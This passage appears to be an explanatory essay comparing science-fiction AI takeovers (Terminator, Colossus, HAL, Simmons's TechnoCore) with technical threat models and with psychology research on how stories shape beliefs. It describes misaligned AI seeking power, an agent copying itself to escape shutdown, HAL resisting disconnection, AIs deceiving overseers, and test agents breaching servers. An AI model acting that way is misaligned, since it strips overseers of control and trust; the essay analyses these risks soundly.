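# Science-fiction AI takeovers, public intuitions about AI risk, and the technical concerns

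## Takeover stories and threat models

An AI takeover is an outcome in which artificial intelligence systems, rather than humans, hold decisive power over the future. Playwrights, novelists and film-makers have imagined such outcomes for more than a century, and many people get their first idea of dangerous AI from a film such as *The Terminator*. Some founders of computing also took the possibility seriously. In the 2020s, as AI systems grew more capable, it became a subject for laboratories, governments and pollsters.

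The fiction and the research share some origins. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in 1951 that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. To describe how, he referred to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which the characters ban machinery for fear of what it might become. Even so, a text about a takeover may be good as a story and poor as an analysis, or the reverse.

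### Four terms

The definition of a takeover does not require killing or malice. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, two defence computers gain control of American and Soviet nuclear missiles and start giving orders to the governments that built them. Most people survive, but this is a takeover because they no longer decide anything that matters. A single murderous robot does not count as a takeover, however many people it kills.

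Researchers also use the term "loss of control", which overlaps with takeover. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that drew on more than 100 experts, uses it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that enough disruption can make people lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, if malfunctioning software wrecked a country's payment system, the government might lose control of events without any machine running the country.

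A trope is a plot element that recurs across many stories, such as a computer becoming self-aware and rebelling. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov called the wider family of such plots the "Frankenstein complex", after Mary Shelley's 1818 novel about a creature that turns on its maker. Tropes save writers time because an audience that has met this one before needs little explanation when a computer announces that it has become self-aware.

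Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues give a harmless example, in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent had learned a goal that matched the intended one only as long as the coin stayed put. Some authors use the word more narrowly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reserves it for cases where the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, such as by giving a confident answer that satisfies its human overseers but that it knows is wrong. The paper counts it as a mistake when an AI running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it did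 not know the line needed maintenance, and as misuse when a hacker tells an AI to attack the grid. This report uses the broader sense of misalignment, but many AI accidents involve no conflict of aims.

A threat model is an explicit, step-by-step account of how a system's properties and circumstances could lead to harm, which other people can examine. The term comes from computer security, where it refers to working out in advance how an attacker might get in. The philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, defines the AI version as a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. For example, suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its cloud servers, and the agent's goal differs from the one the company intended. Being switched off would prevent the agent from reaching its goal, so it copies itself to machines the company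 does not control, and the company cannot get it back. A sceptic can dispute any of these steps, for instance by arguing that the agent lacks the skill to copy itself or that the company never gave it the necessary permissions.

### The stories people cite

*R.U.R.*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. Its robots are artificial servants who grow more capable, revolt against their masters and kill most of humanity. They act in anger and with little foresight, since the massacre also destroys the secret of making more robots.

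In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship and has to keep secrets from its crew. When the astronauts plan to disconnect it, HAL decides that they are endangering the mission and kills everyone aboard except the commander. HAL never controls anything larger than the ship, so this is not strictly a takeover, but people cite it alongside takeover stories because HAL resists being disconnected.

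*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) is closer to the definition. The United States gives control of its nuclear weapons to a computer, Colossus, whose purpose is to prevent war. Colossus joins forces with its Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and they impose peace by threatening and killing people who resist. Colossus delivers what its builders asked for, but in a form that none of them would have accepted. The film thus dramatised misalignment decades before the word was common.

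In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network called Skynet decides that people are a threat and starts a nuclear war to exterminate them. Years later, it sends a robot assassin into the past to kill the mother of the human resistance's leader. In *The Matrix* (1999), the machines have already won when the film begins. They use humans as a source of energy and keep them docile with a simulation of ordinary late-twentieth-century life.

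The TechnoCore in Dan Simmons's Hyperion novels also belongs on this list, but the list is one-sided. Asimov wrote dozens of stories about robots that obey built-in laws against harming people, and Data, the android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, is among the most decent characters aboard. The oldest intelligent machines in Western literature, the golden attendants in Homer's *Iliad*, are faithful servants. These examples appear in the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report based on workshops with more than 150 participants from science, the humanities, media and politics. The report also notes that Japanese fiction more often portrays the machine as a friend or a tool.

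Some stories put friendly machines in charge, and these are also takeovers by the definition above. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, vast, kindly AIs called Minds govern a whole society, and in several Asimov stories a computer named Multivac runs the world with little objection from people. Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) is an uneasy case between friendly and hostile takeover. Its robots exist to serve people and guard them from harm, and they do this so thoroughly that they forbid people to do anything risky.

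### What each kind of text has to do

The rebellions dominate the popular list partly because conflict keeps people watching. According to the Royal Society report, storytelling favours conflict, and a perfect world makes for a dull story. Money adds to the effect in film, because studios approve new productions based on the success of earlier ones. Lana Wachowski, who co-directed *The Matrix*, has complained that the system "abhors originality". A takeover plot that sold tickets in 1984 therefore had a better chance of reaching the screen again than an untried idea about AI, regardless of which was more likely to happen.

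A story has to hold an audience, and its events have to fit together, but they do not have to be probable, so none of this is a fault in the stories. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), engineers keep adding memory and processors to an overworked computer until one day it wakes up, and the novel needs no further explanation. A threat model would need one. *Threat Models (AI)*, by Quinn and Pfau on the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, cites Rohin Shah's view that an ideal threat model joins an account of how people come to build very capable AI with an account of how that AI then leads to catastrophe. Heinlein's explanation would be inadequate as the first of these.

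Takeover stories and threat models treat dates differently. *Terminator 2* (1991) set Skynet's nuclear attack on August 29, 1997, and the film was no worse for it when the day passed without an attack. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith chose the year 2070 partly so that he and many readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or falsified.

Carlsmith's report remains one of the most fully developed threat models of AI takeover. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion; that make and carry out plans; and that model reasonably accurately what gaining power over people would achieve. The argument has six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true.

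1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build versions that never seek power in unintended ways than versions that would do so but still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will in fact seek power in this way, with very large effects (Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars of damage).
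5. The power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Any of these premises could turn out to be false. Engineers may find reliable training methods, which would make the third premise false. Companies may decide that human-operated tools are more useful than independent agents, which would weaken the second. Or the systems may misbehave early and visibly, so that people correct the problem long before the fifth premise applies. Readers who disagree about the conclusion can use the list to find which premise they disagree about.

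Each of the six premises assumes the ones before it, so the probability that all six are true is the product of their conditional probabilities. A reader who thought each premise 80 percent likely, given the earlier ones, would put the whole argument at about 26 percent. Carlsmith originally estimated roughly 5 percent, and had raised this to more than 10 percent by May 2022. Carlsmith calls the figure subjective and highly unstable, and warns that breaking an argument into steps brings its own problems.

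That warning deserves some weight, since a number can make a guess look like a measurement. In *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Axios collected estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy put it at 99.99 percent, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considered it much less likely than nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, put it at 10 to 20 percent and said that anyone offering such figures is guessing. The respondents were also not all estimating the same event, since some use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or humans losing control of society. The main contribution of Carlsmith's method is its list of premises, and the final number is much less reliable.

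Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that would all have to hold before AI systems escaped human control, without calculating a combined probability. The systems need sufficient capabilities, such as long-range planning and evading oversight. They also need a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, either because someone instructs them to or because they are misaligned. Finally, people have to deploy them in a setting that gives them the opportunity, such as one with access to cloud servers or permission to move money. A customer-service chatbot without such access is unlikely to be able to copy itself elsewhere.

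Conditions like these need rechecking as the technology changes. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents did not yet have the necessary capabilities, because they lost track of long tasks and could not reliably complete the steps needed to replicate themselves. They also noted that the length of task agents could manage alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That summer, during a test at OpenAI, AI agents unexpectedly got onto the internet and broke into another company's servers, in an intrusion that lasted days. The episode was far from a takeover, but it matters to anyone relying on the February assessment because it bears directly on two of the conditions, what such agents can do and what access they can get.

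A threat model may also leave some of its conditions untested, provided the author is open about it. Bales distinguishes assessing a claim about the future from assuming it, and chooses to assume. Bales supposes that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that nobody builds an AI with limitless desires, then asks whether many smaller harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and job losses, could still lead to catastrophe by making one another worse. The conclusion depends on these assumptions. Bales compares the exercise to the work of NASA engineers, who look for ways a space mission might fail that are plausible enough to plan for, without trying to prove that any of them will happen.

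Takeover stories and threat models overlap. Quinn and Pfau define a threat model as "a story of how a particular risk" plays out, and researchers do write narrative scenarios, some with invented companies and dates. A scenario told as a story can still be a threat model if its author states which conditions the outcome depends on. Calling a scenario a threat model does not guarantee its quality, however. Bengio and colleagues list a lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence on loss of control. *Solving the Right Problem*, a review project by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute, starts from the complaint that the field has no consolidated overview of its threat models, so researchers and policymakers may be working from different ones without realising it.

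### Three questions

A reader can put the same three questions to a film and to a threat model.

Čapek's robots turn against people out of anger, whereas the agent in the coin experiment misbehaved without hostility because it had learned the wrong goal.

Skynet gains power because the military gives it weapons from the start. Carlsmith has to explain why people would deploy a dangerous system at all, and how its influence could then grow from causing costly damage to controlling everyone.

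Takeover stories and threat models differ in what people can do about a takeover. In *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, a small band of fighters resists after the machines have struck. In *Colossus*, every attempt to stop the machine fails. In a threat model, each condition for a takeover is a point where people could intervene earlier, for instance by changing how developers train a system or by refusing it the permissions it would need.

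## The TechnoCore in Dan Simmons's Hyperion novels

The TechnoCore is a community of independent AIs in four novels by the American writer Dan Simmons. Unlike Skynet, which starts out with weapons, it gets its power by making itself useful. It advises the human government and supplies the technology that holds an interstellar civilisation together, and most of the people who rely on it have no idea that anything is wrong. Some of what the Core does resembles things that AI researchers worry about and some is pure fantasy, often in the same chapter, which makes it a good worked example.

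*Hyperion* (1989) and *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990) tell one continuous story, which *Endymion* (1996) and *The Rise of Endymion* (1997) pick up nearly three centuries later. Simmons revised his account of the Core along the way. Characters in the later books correct what earlier characters believed about it, including where it is and whether it survived, so an accurate summary of the first two novels can be wrong about the series as a whole.

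### Allies with plans of their own

The story is set centuries from now, when people live on some two hundred worlds under a government called the Hegemony of Man. They left Earth after a black hole seemed to destroy it, an accident they call the Big Mistake. The AIs once worked for humans but, in a line from *Hyperion* quoted in Shmoop's study guide *The TechnoCore*, "peacefully seceded from human control more than three centuries ago". The poet Martin Silenus, who slept through the secession on a long space voyage, recalls that the Core afterwards "offered its help as an ally rather than a slave". Ahonen (2022), in *Tietoisuuden virtausta kvasihavainnoituvissa Gibson-matriiseissa*, a Finnish master's thesis on the AIs in the first novel, quotes this passage and many of the others relevant here.

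As allies, the AIs advise the Hegemony's leaders through an official council, watch over its data networks and sometimes predict natural disasters in time for people to avoid them. Their advice can look humane, as when the council joined the public in calling for withdrawal from a bloody war on the planet Bressia while a small group of senators insisted on fighting on. The Hegemony also believes it has set some limits, since its agreements with the Core allow only a handful of cybrids, human bodies controlled by an AI. But almost nobody knows where the Core physically is, and the detective Brawne Lamia supposes that the head of government might be the only exception.

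The Core's main gift to humanity is the farcaster, a doorway that takes a person instantly from one planet to another. At the height of his wealth, Silenus owns a house with rooms on three dozen worlds and a portal in every doorway. A river runs through portals from planet to planet. Human scientists invented a faster-than-light starship drive by themselves, but travellers who use it come home to find that years have passed, so it can't replace the farcaster in ordinary life. The Core designed the portals and runs them, and people use them without understanding how they work.

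In one of the stories in *Hyperion*, the people of the ocean planet Maui-Covenant rebel against the opening of a portal that will link their world to others and bring in hordes of tourists. The Hegemony crushes them and ruins the planet's ecology. Chachra (2024), in *VURT YOUR ENTHUSIASM (8)*, reads the damage to the islands' people and wildlife as a parable about the costs of our own networks. The reading is fair. The Core barely appears in that part of the book, and human beings do the damage for the sake of a transport link.

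The Ousters, humans who rejected the Core's technology and live in deep space, serve as a comparison group. A Hegemony diplomat known only as the Consul spends time with them and concludes that they have kept evolving, in their art and ethics as well as their bodies, while people in the Hegemony live in pale copies of Earth's old cultures. The Consul also learns that the Core had planned the Big Mistake, including both the loss of Earth and the scattering of humanity that followed, and that it had a policy of exterminating any intelligent species that might one day compete with it.

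### Three factions and a god

Lamia learns about the Core's politics from a client named Johnny. He is a cybrid, a body run by an AI, and the Core modelled his personality on the English poet John Keats using Keats's poems, letters and friends' recollections. Johnny hires her to investigate his own murder, by which he means a break in the connection between his body and the AI. They raid the Core's records in virtual reality, and Johnny explains that its AIs have split into three groups.

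The Stables think the Core needs some symbiosis with humanity. The Volatiles regard people as a threat and want to destroy them. The Ultimates have spent five centuries on the Ultimate Intelligence project, an attempt to build a mind so far above their own that it would amount to a god. They would keep humanity or let it die, depending on which suited the project. The Ultimates come closest to the agent in the coin experiment, since they could do people terrible harm without any hostility towards them.

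Reference works disagree about the factions. In The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Simmons, Dan*, the critic John Clute counts two, one that thinks the universe needs order and one that thinks it needs chaos. Webb (2019), in *The Hyperion Cantos by Dan Simmons*, counts three but describes the Ultimates as ready to make way for a negotiated new order, which sounds much gentler than Johnny's account. The passages Ahonen quotes show that there are three factions and, at least for the first novel, support the harsher view of the Ultimates. Johnny says human survival interests them "only in how it applies to the project".

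The AIs want to build a greater intelligence partly because their predictions are incomplete. According to Johnny, the Core already knows the physical, human and AI future to 98.9995 percent for at least the next two centuries, but its formulas have never worked for the planet Hyperion. Hyperion is home to the Time Tombs, which travel backwards through time, and to the Shrike, a metal creature covered in blades that impales people on a gigantic steel tree. The forecasts do consistently show an interstellar war coming, and the Ultimates cite this as a reason to hurry the project. The Stables also support the project, but because it gives them an excuse to put off any rash decision about humanity until they have accounted for all the variables.

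*The Fall of Hyperion* adds a second god, which evolves from humanity. Webb explains that in the far future this god, a trinity of Intellect, Empathy and the Void Which Binds (roughly, quantum reality), will be at war with the machines' Ultimate Intelligence. Empathy has fled back in time to escape the war. The AIs made the Shrike to lure Empathy out by broadcasting human agony, and they made the Keats cybrids to provide a body to trap it in. The cybrids spoil the plan by siding with people.

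### The decision to destroy the portals

The Core has also been secretly using human brains as computing hardware. It uses the neurons of people who pass through its portals to work on the Ultimate Intelligence, and none of them has noticed. A reader in the thread *Hyperion -- Is there a FAQ?* describes a further stage of the plan, in which the Core would pack people into vast underground labyrinths and run on their bodies forever. This is a fan's reconstruction, and the same reader complains about how much the later books rewrote.

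After the Hegemony sends its fleets to defend Hyperion from the Ousters, a much larger attack hits the Hegemony's central worlds. Everyone blames the Ousters, but Meina Gladstone, who heads the government, gets a different account from three sources. The Consul learns from the Ousters' leaders that they attacked only Hyperion. A naval officer transmits the autopsy of a supposed Ouster, whose body consumes itself as a dead cybrid's does. Joseph Severn, a second Keats cybrid, tells her in a dream that the Core lives inside the farcaster network.

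The Core has meanwhile offered the Hegemony a weapon that would wipe out the Ouster fleet at Hyperion, along with everyone on the planet's surface. Gladstone turns against her allies and orders the military to destroy all the portals at once. Webb describes the portal network as having "both aided and enslaved humanity". Without it, travel between worlds that once took a single step takes years. Civilisation collapses on many worlds, and riots break out. Gladstone lets a mob kill her as partial penance for what she has done.

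Webb says that the Core dies with the network. Gladstone would have agreed, and so would most readers in 1990.

### The Church and the cruciform

The Core survived, and in *Endymion* it has a new partner in the Pax, the government through which the Catholic Church rules human space. According to Kirkus Reviews, the Pax rules "through its possession" of cruciforms, cross-shaped parasites that bring their hosts back from the dead. Pax leaders secretly work with the Core, which supplies the cruciforms.

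Cruciforms are much less attractive when they first appear, in *Hyperion*. A priest finds a remote tribe whose members have died and revived so many times, each time as a copy of the last copy, that they have lost their sexual characteristics, their hair and most of their intelligence. The parasite also causes terrible pain if its host moves too far from its source. By the time of *Endymion* the Core has fixed these faults, and people revive as themselves.

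This arrangement closely resembles the old one, except that the Core now offers something close to immortality instead of instant travel. People again accept without knowing the harm involved. The Core has also made the armed forces dependent on cruciforms, because the Pax's fastest ships cross space almost instantly but kill everyone aboard, so only crews who can be resurrected can use them. In *The Rise of Endymion*, the narrator, Raul Endymion, learns that the cruciform parasites give the Core access to human brains again, and that it kills people when it needs more processing power. Each resurrection also does lasting damage to the Void Which Binds.

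Aenea, the daughter of Lamia and Johnny, ends this second takeover. People who drink a communion containing her blood can no longer carry a cruciform and gain a direct connection to the Void. She spreads the communion from planet to planet until the Church captures her and burns her to death. As she dies, the Void carries her thoughts to most of humanity, and people rebel against both the Pax and the Core. Each of Aenea's followers has to give up the promise of living forever, whereas Gladstone had made one decision for everyone.

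In the last novel, Aenea traces the Core's origin to Tierra, a real computer simulation that the ecologist Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s. Ray wrote a short program that only copied itself, and left it to multiply in a simulated computer where copies competed for memory and processor time. Copying errors produced variants, and some were soon little more than half the length of the original because they had lost the instructions for copying and used their neighbours' instead. Ray had not designed these parasites. In the novel, the Core's AIs descend from such parasites and still live off others.

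Simmons must have added this explanation later, since *Hyperion* came out before Ray's experiment. *The Rise of Endymion* opens with an acknowledgement to Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control*, a popular book about machines that evolve and organise themselves. The experiment is sound enough, but the novel uses it loosely. Ray's parasites needed a simulated computer to run, and nothing in Tierra explains how a few dozen instructions could grow into a civilisation. Even if a system's distant ancestors were parasites, that would not determine its character, and someone assessing it would have to look at what it does now.

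### The parts with technical counterparts

The Hegemony's dependence on the TechnoCore is the closest match to the technical concerns. Researchers use the term gradual disempowerment for humans losing influence step by step, without any revolt, as their institutions come to rely on AI. The Hegemony is far into this process when *Hyperion* begins. Simmons also deals with why people would go along with it, a question *The Terminator* hardly touches. A door to another planet is the kind of strong incentive that Carlsmith's second premise requires.

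In the novels, the Core planned the Hegemony's dependence before the Hegemony existed, but gradual disempowerment doesn't require a plan. A government could hand over its forecasting, then its logistics, then the drafting of its laws, each time for good reasons and to systems with no intention of taking control, and still find that it could not take them back. Someone who learned about dependence from *Hyperion* might look for a conspirator and stop worrying when they didn't find one.

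Concealment has a counterpart too, on a much smaller scale, in the knowingly wrong answers that Shah and colleagues describe. A researcher can look for those in one system doing one task. Simmons asks his readers to believe in a secret that millions of quarrelling AIs keep for centuries, which is a lot to ask. The more useful part is Gladstone's position once she becomes suspicious. The Core supplies her forecasts and watches her networks, so she has to find evidence that did not come through it. The autopsy and the Consul's visit to the enemy are things a real government could imitate. (The dream is not.)

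Disagreement among the AIs is less common in takeover stories than one might expect. Ahonen contrasts the Core with the Blight in Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a single superintelligence that spreads across star systems on its own and has no internal politics. Some technical work, including Bales's, also does not assume a single dominant AI. Multi-agent threat models cover harms that arise when many systems interact.

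Simmons shows convincingly how little protection people get from a divided opponent. The split helps them a little, since they learn much of what they know about the Core from Johnny and Severn, who are its own creations. But even in the future that the Stables prefer, the AIs would decide how much symbiosis was necessary. The factions are less realistic. They behave like human political parties, and when one AI wants to warn another, it has a body murdered, like what Ahonen calls a manipulative crime syndicate. Real systems from competing companies could get in each other's way, or cooperate in ways their owners never intended, without holding any opinions about humanity.

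Unlike HAL, the Core hardly needs to resist being switched off, because by the time anyone wants to disconnect it, doing so means wrecking two hundred worlds. By the standard that Bengio and colleagues use, the Hegemony lost control long before the attack, though nobody could have said exactly when. Gladstone's order shows how much harm regaining control can do.

In the later novels, Gladstone's sacrifice turns out to have failed, even though she carried it out in full, because the Core did not depend on the network in the way she believed. An off switch therefore works only if people are willing to accept the harm it causes and know where the system is running. For three hundred years the Hegemony met neither condition. It became willing within a few days, but it never learned where the Core was running.

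### The parts without

The Core's use of human brains is the clearest case of a feature with no technical counterpart. Nobody knows how to run a program on the brain of a person walking through a door, and AI developers have little reason to want to, because they can buy chips that run all day and accept a copy of any software. Today's AI systems do depend on human minds in another sense, since they learn from text that people wrote, but learning from someone's letters, as the Core did with Keats, does not mean computing with that person's neurons. The human power supply in *The Matrix* also lacks a technical counterpart. In both stories, using humans this way gives the machines a reason to keep them alive and captive, which the plot requires.

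Ahonen points out that real AI systems also process large amounts of data to make forecasts, and that only the scale and accuracy of the Core's predictions are fictional. Those differences are enormous, though. Weather forecasters can't predict details more than about two weeks ahead, while the Core claims to predict almost everything, including human decisions, for two hundred years. A threat model that gave an AI such foresight would assume its conclusion, since nobody could surprise the system.

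The machine theology comes from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist who believed that consciousness was evolving towards a final union with God, which he called the Omega Point. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 17.5*, a newsletter about the politics of AI, argues that Simmons built the whole series on this framework and gave the Core its own version of the goal. AI research has no counterpart to a god at the end of history, but researchers do study the idea of AIs designing a more capable AI. Ahonen compares this to the singularity, the idea that machines which improve themselves would pass beyond human control. The Ultimates' plan would put the Core in the same position that people put themselves in by building it, because, according to Johnny, the new mind's motives would be as far beyond the Core as the Core's are beyond humanity.

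Time travel is the hardest feature of the novels to translate into a threat model, which traces causes forward in time. Much of the danger in *Hyperion* comes from a war in the far future, which no engineer or government can do anything about. That danger reaches the present through the Shrike, a creature that Webb calls "an agent of predestination".

Ahonen would add consciousness to the list. The first novel also contains simpler machines, such as a starship that takes spoken orders and a damaged spacesuit that tries to seal its own leaks, and in the thesis Ahonen considers these fairly close to real software. The Core's AIs, however, are persons with tastes and grudges who live in a realm of pure mind, and Ahonen considers them closer to the gods of Greek myth than to any existing program. That judgement dates from 2022, and AI systems have since become far more capable. It still holds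 for the AIs' godlike traits, but an AI that advises a government looks much less exotic now than it did then.

### Awards and influence

The books were a great success within science fiction. *Hyperion* won the Locus Award and the Hugo Award, which members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on. *The Fall of Hyperion* won a Locus and the British Science Fiction Association's award, and *The Rise of Endymion* won another Locus. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction ranks the series as the most ambitious space epic since E. E. Smith's Lensman stories, which began in the 1930s. Simmons died in February 2026, and Clute wrote in his revised entry the following month that the work has not dated.

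Awards of this kind show what keen readers of the genre admired, but they are poor evidence about the general public, most of whom have never read the books. Film companies and a television channel announced adaptations in 2009, 2015 and 2021, but none had been released when Simmons died, so the Core has never had an audience as large as Skynet's.

No study appears to have measured whether the novels change readers' beliefs about AI. The academic work on them is literary analysis. Marszalski (2015), in *Humanity’s Transhuman Future and the Ethics of the Other*, examines how all four books treat the evolution of humans into something else. Otero i Besoli (2024) compares Simmons's future with present-day debates about posthumanism, and Ahonen uses close reading.

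A few individual readers do think about technology with the novels in mind. Chachra and Saunders both drew on them decades after publication. Even these readers may not know how the books influenced them. Saunders reports that Teilhard's ideas have kept coming back over the years, for no obvious reason, and wonders whether it was "just residual Hyperion stuff, hanging out in the synapses".

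## How a story becomes a belief

Nobody can check Saunders's suspicion about leftover *Hyperion* directly, because that would require knowing what the same reader would believe without having read the novel. Psychologists and communication researchers have instead studied groups of people and described several ways an invented event can affect what someone believes about the real world.

A man who thinks that an AI might well start a nuclear war may have come to believe it in one of several ways. He may remember a scene from *The Terminator* as soon as the subject comes up, and the danger seems greater because the scene comes to mind so easily (availability). He may have watched hostile computers on television since childhood and slowly come to expect hostility from them, although he couldn't name a single episode (cultivation). He may have been so absorbed in one film that he stopped questioning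 it (narrative transportation). Or he may never have seen any of these films, but his friends use "Skynet" as shorthand for dangerous AI, so every conversation he has about it starts from that plot.

All four could affect the same person, but each requires different evidence. An experimenter can test transportation in an hour with a short story, whereas cultivation takes years and researchers mostly have to look for it in surveys.

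### Availability

In *Availability* (1973), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because common things are easier to remember than rare ones. But famous or dramatic things are also easier to remember, so people tend to overestimate how common or likely they are.

In one of their ten studies, people listened to a recording of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, while others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Afterwards, 99 listeners judged whether their list had more men or more women, and 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. Other listeners wrote down the names they could remember, recalling on average 12.3 of the 19 very famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones. The study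 doesn't show whether people judged by how easily names came to mind or by how many they could recall, because the very famous names had the advantage in both.

Another of the studies is weaker than it looks. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters, such as K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Most people favoured the first position, which was wrong for all five. But the word count behind the study lists only eight consonants that are more common in third position, and all five test letters were among them. Always guessing the first position would therefore have been right for most consonants, even though it failed for every letter in the test.

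A 1978 study by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people to compare causes of death. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, summarises it in his essay *Availability*. People thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, but disease killed about sixteen times as many. They also thought homicide was more common than suicide, but suicide was twice as common. An obvious explanation is that people hear much more about murders.

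Unlike the answers to these questions, the chance of an AI takeover can't be looked up. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge events with no track record by trying to imagine a path from the present to the event, and consider the event likely if a path comes to mind easily or is especially compelling. Their example was a film about an accidental nuclear war, which makes such a war seem likelier to people who have just seen it. They appealed to the reader's own experience and didn't test the claim. The name study shows that memorable examples can distort a count, but concluding that *The Terminator* distorts forecasts requires a further inference.

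### Cultivation

George Gerbner, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, was more interested in how thousands of hours of television affect people than in the effects of single films. He and his colleagues began recording the content of American television drama in 1967, and they describe their method in a chapter of the research handbook *Media Effects* (Bryant and Zillmann, 2002). They first identify where television differs from life. For example, half or more of television characters were involved in violence each week, while fewer than 1 percent of Americans were victims of violent crime in a year. They then survey the public and check whether heavy viewers give answers closer to the television version than light viewers of similar age, education and income do.

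Heavy viewers tended to overestimate how many people are involved in violence, and they agreed more often that most people can't be trusted. The pattern varied between groups. In *Mainstreaming America* (1980), Gerbner's team reported that light viewers with middle or high incomes were much less likely than poorer light viewers to expect to encounter violence. Among heavy viewers, the better-off were nearly as likely as the poor to expect it. Later surveys found a similar pattern with education. Among people who had been to college, 28 percent of light viewers and 43 percent of heavy viewers scored high on an index of seeing the world as mean. Among people who hadn't, the figure was 53 percent for both light and heavy viewers.

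The effects are small. Across hundreds of studies, the typical correlation between viewing and beliefs is about 0.10, so viewing accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in people's beliefs. Gerbner and colleagues reply that a small shift across a whole population can matter, just as a change of a few degrees in average temperature is enough for an ice age.

Researchers in other countries did not always find the effect. A British study found little support for it, and a Dutch one found only weak associations. Gerbner's team attributes the British result to the low level of violence in British programmes, and the Dutch result to heavy viewers watching more informational programmes but about as much fiction as light viewers. These explanations are reasonable, but a theory becomes harder to test when its defenders can explain each failure afterwards.

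A bigger problem is showing that television causes the fear. People in a dangerous neighbourhood may stay in and watch more television, and they may distrust strangers for good reasons. Researchers can adjust for income and education, but not for every such difference. Gerbner and colleagues call the question of which comes first "misleading and irrelevant", because people grow up with television from birth. That may be fair when describing a culture, but anyone who wants to know whether films make people afraid of AI has to answer the question.

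The communication researcher L. J. Shrum has connected cultivation with availability. In Shrum's studies, heavy viewers answered questions about society faster than light viewers, and their answers leaned towards how television portrays it. Shrum argues that television examples come quickly to heavy viewers' minds and that these viewers don't consider where the examples came from. If this is right, cultivation is partly the result of availability building up over years.

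### Narrative transportation

*The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) defines transportation as absorption in a story, with attention, feelings and mental images all focused on its events. An absorbed reader has less attention for facts that contradict the story and is less inclined to argue with it.

In their first experiment, 97 students read a nine-page story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The students then answered questions about their beliefs and rated how absorbed they had been, including whether their minds had wandered. The more absorbed half considered such violence more likely than the other half did. They also tended to want tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients, though that difference was less certain. The story didn't argue for either view.

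In the second experiment, Green and Brock asked readers to circle anything in the story that seemed false. The more absorbed readers circled about four passages on average, and the others more than ten. This could mean that absorption lowers resistance, or that people who find a story unconvincing never become absorbed in it.

To separate cause from effect, Green and Brock needed to change how absorbed readers were. They told some readers to imagine themselves as a character and others to look for words too difficult for a ten-year-old. In the second and third experiments, these instructions made no reliable difference to absorption, apparently because the murder story was too gripping. Some students looking for difficult words said they had got caught up in the story and forgotten the task.

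The fourth experiment used a milder story about a starving boy and his dog, stranded on an ice floe, who refuse to kill each other. This time the word search did reduce absorption. Readers who did it averaged 4.65 on a seven-point scale of agreement with the story's implied beliefs about loyalty, compared with 4.86 for people who read normally and 4.50 for people who hadn't read the story. Absorption therefore seems to have had a small effect, though part of it may be due to comprehension. The difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant when Green and Brock adjusted for scores on a short memory test, but it remained significant when they adjusted for another measure of how much readers had taken in.

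The most relevant finding for science fiction is that labeling a text as fiction made it no less absorbing and, on most measures, no less persuasive. Green and Brock presented the same text to some readers as journalism and to others as fiction. At first many readers forgot the label, which might have explained the result. In the fourth experiment, readers had to confirm the label before they started. Nearly all of them remembered it, and the label still made no difference.

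*Transportation and need for affect in narrative persuasion* (Appel and Richter, 2010) lists several other experiments in which invented stories changed beliefs about the world. In one of them, readers seemed to accept false statements in a story, such as that mental illness is contagious. Green and Brock's story was about a stabbing in a mall, which could really happen, so their results may not apply to stories about impossible things such as time-travelling robots. They also measured beliefs straight after reading, so their results do not show how much of the change was left a month later.

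### A survey on mind uploading and terraforming

A survey published in 2025 in the *Journal of Science Communication* tested whether transportation explains the link between watching science fiction and views about mind uploading (transferring a human mind to a computer) and terraforming (changing another planet so that people can live there), neither of which exists yet. In February 2024, 1,015 American adults reported how often they watched science fiction, how immersed they felt in it, and how closely they followed news about science and technology. They also said whether they supported developing each technology and how likely they thought people were to develop it.

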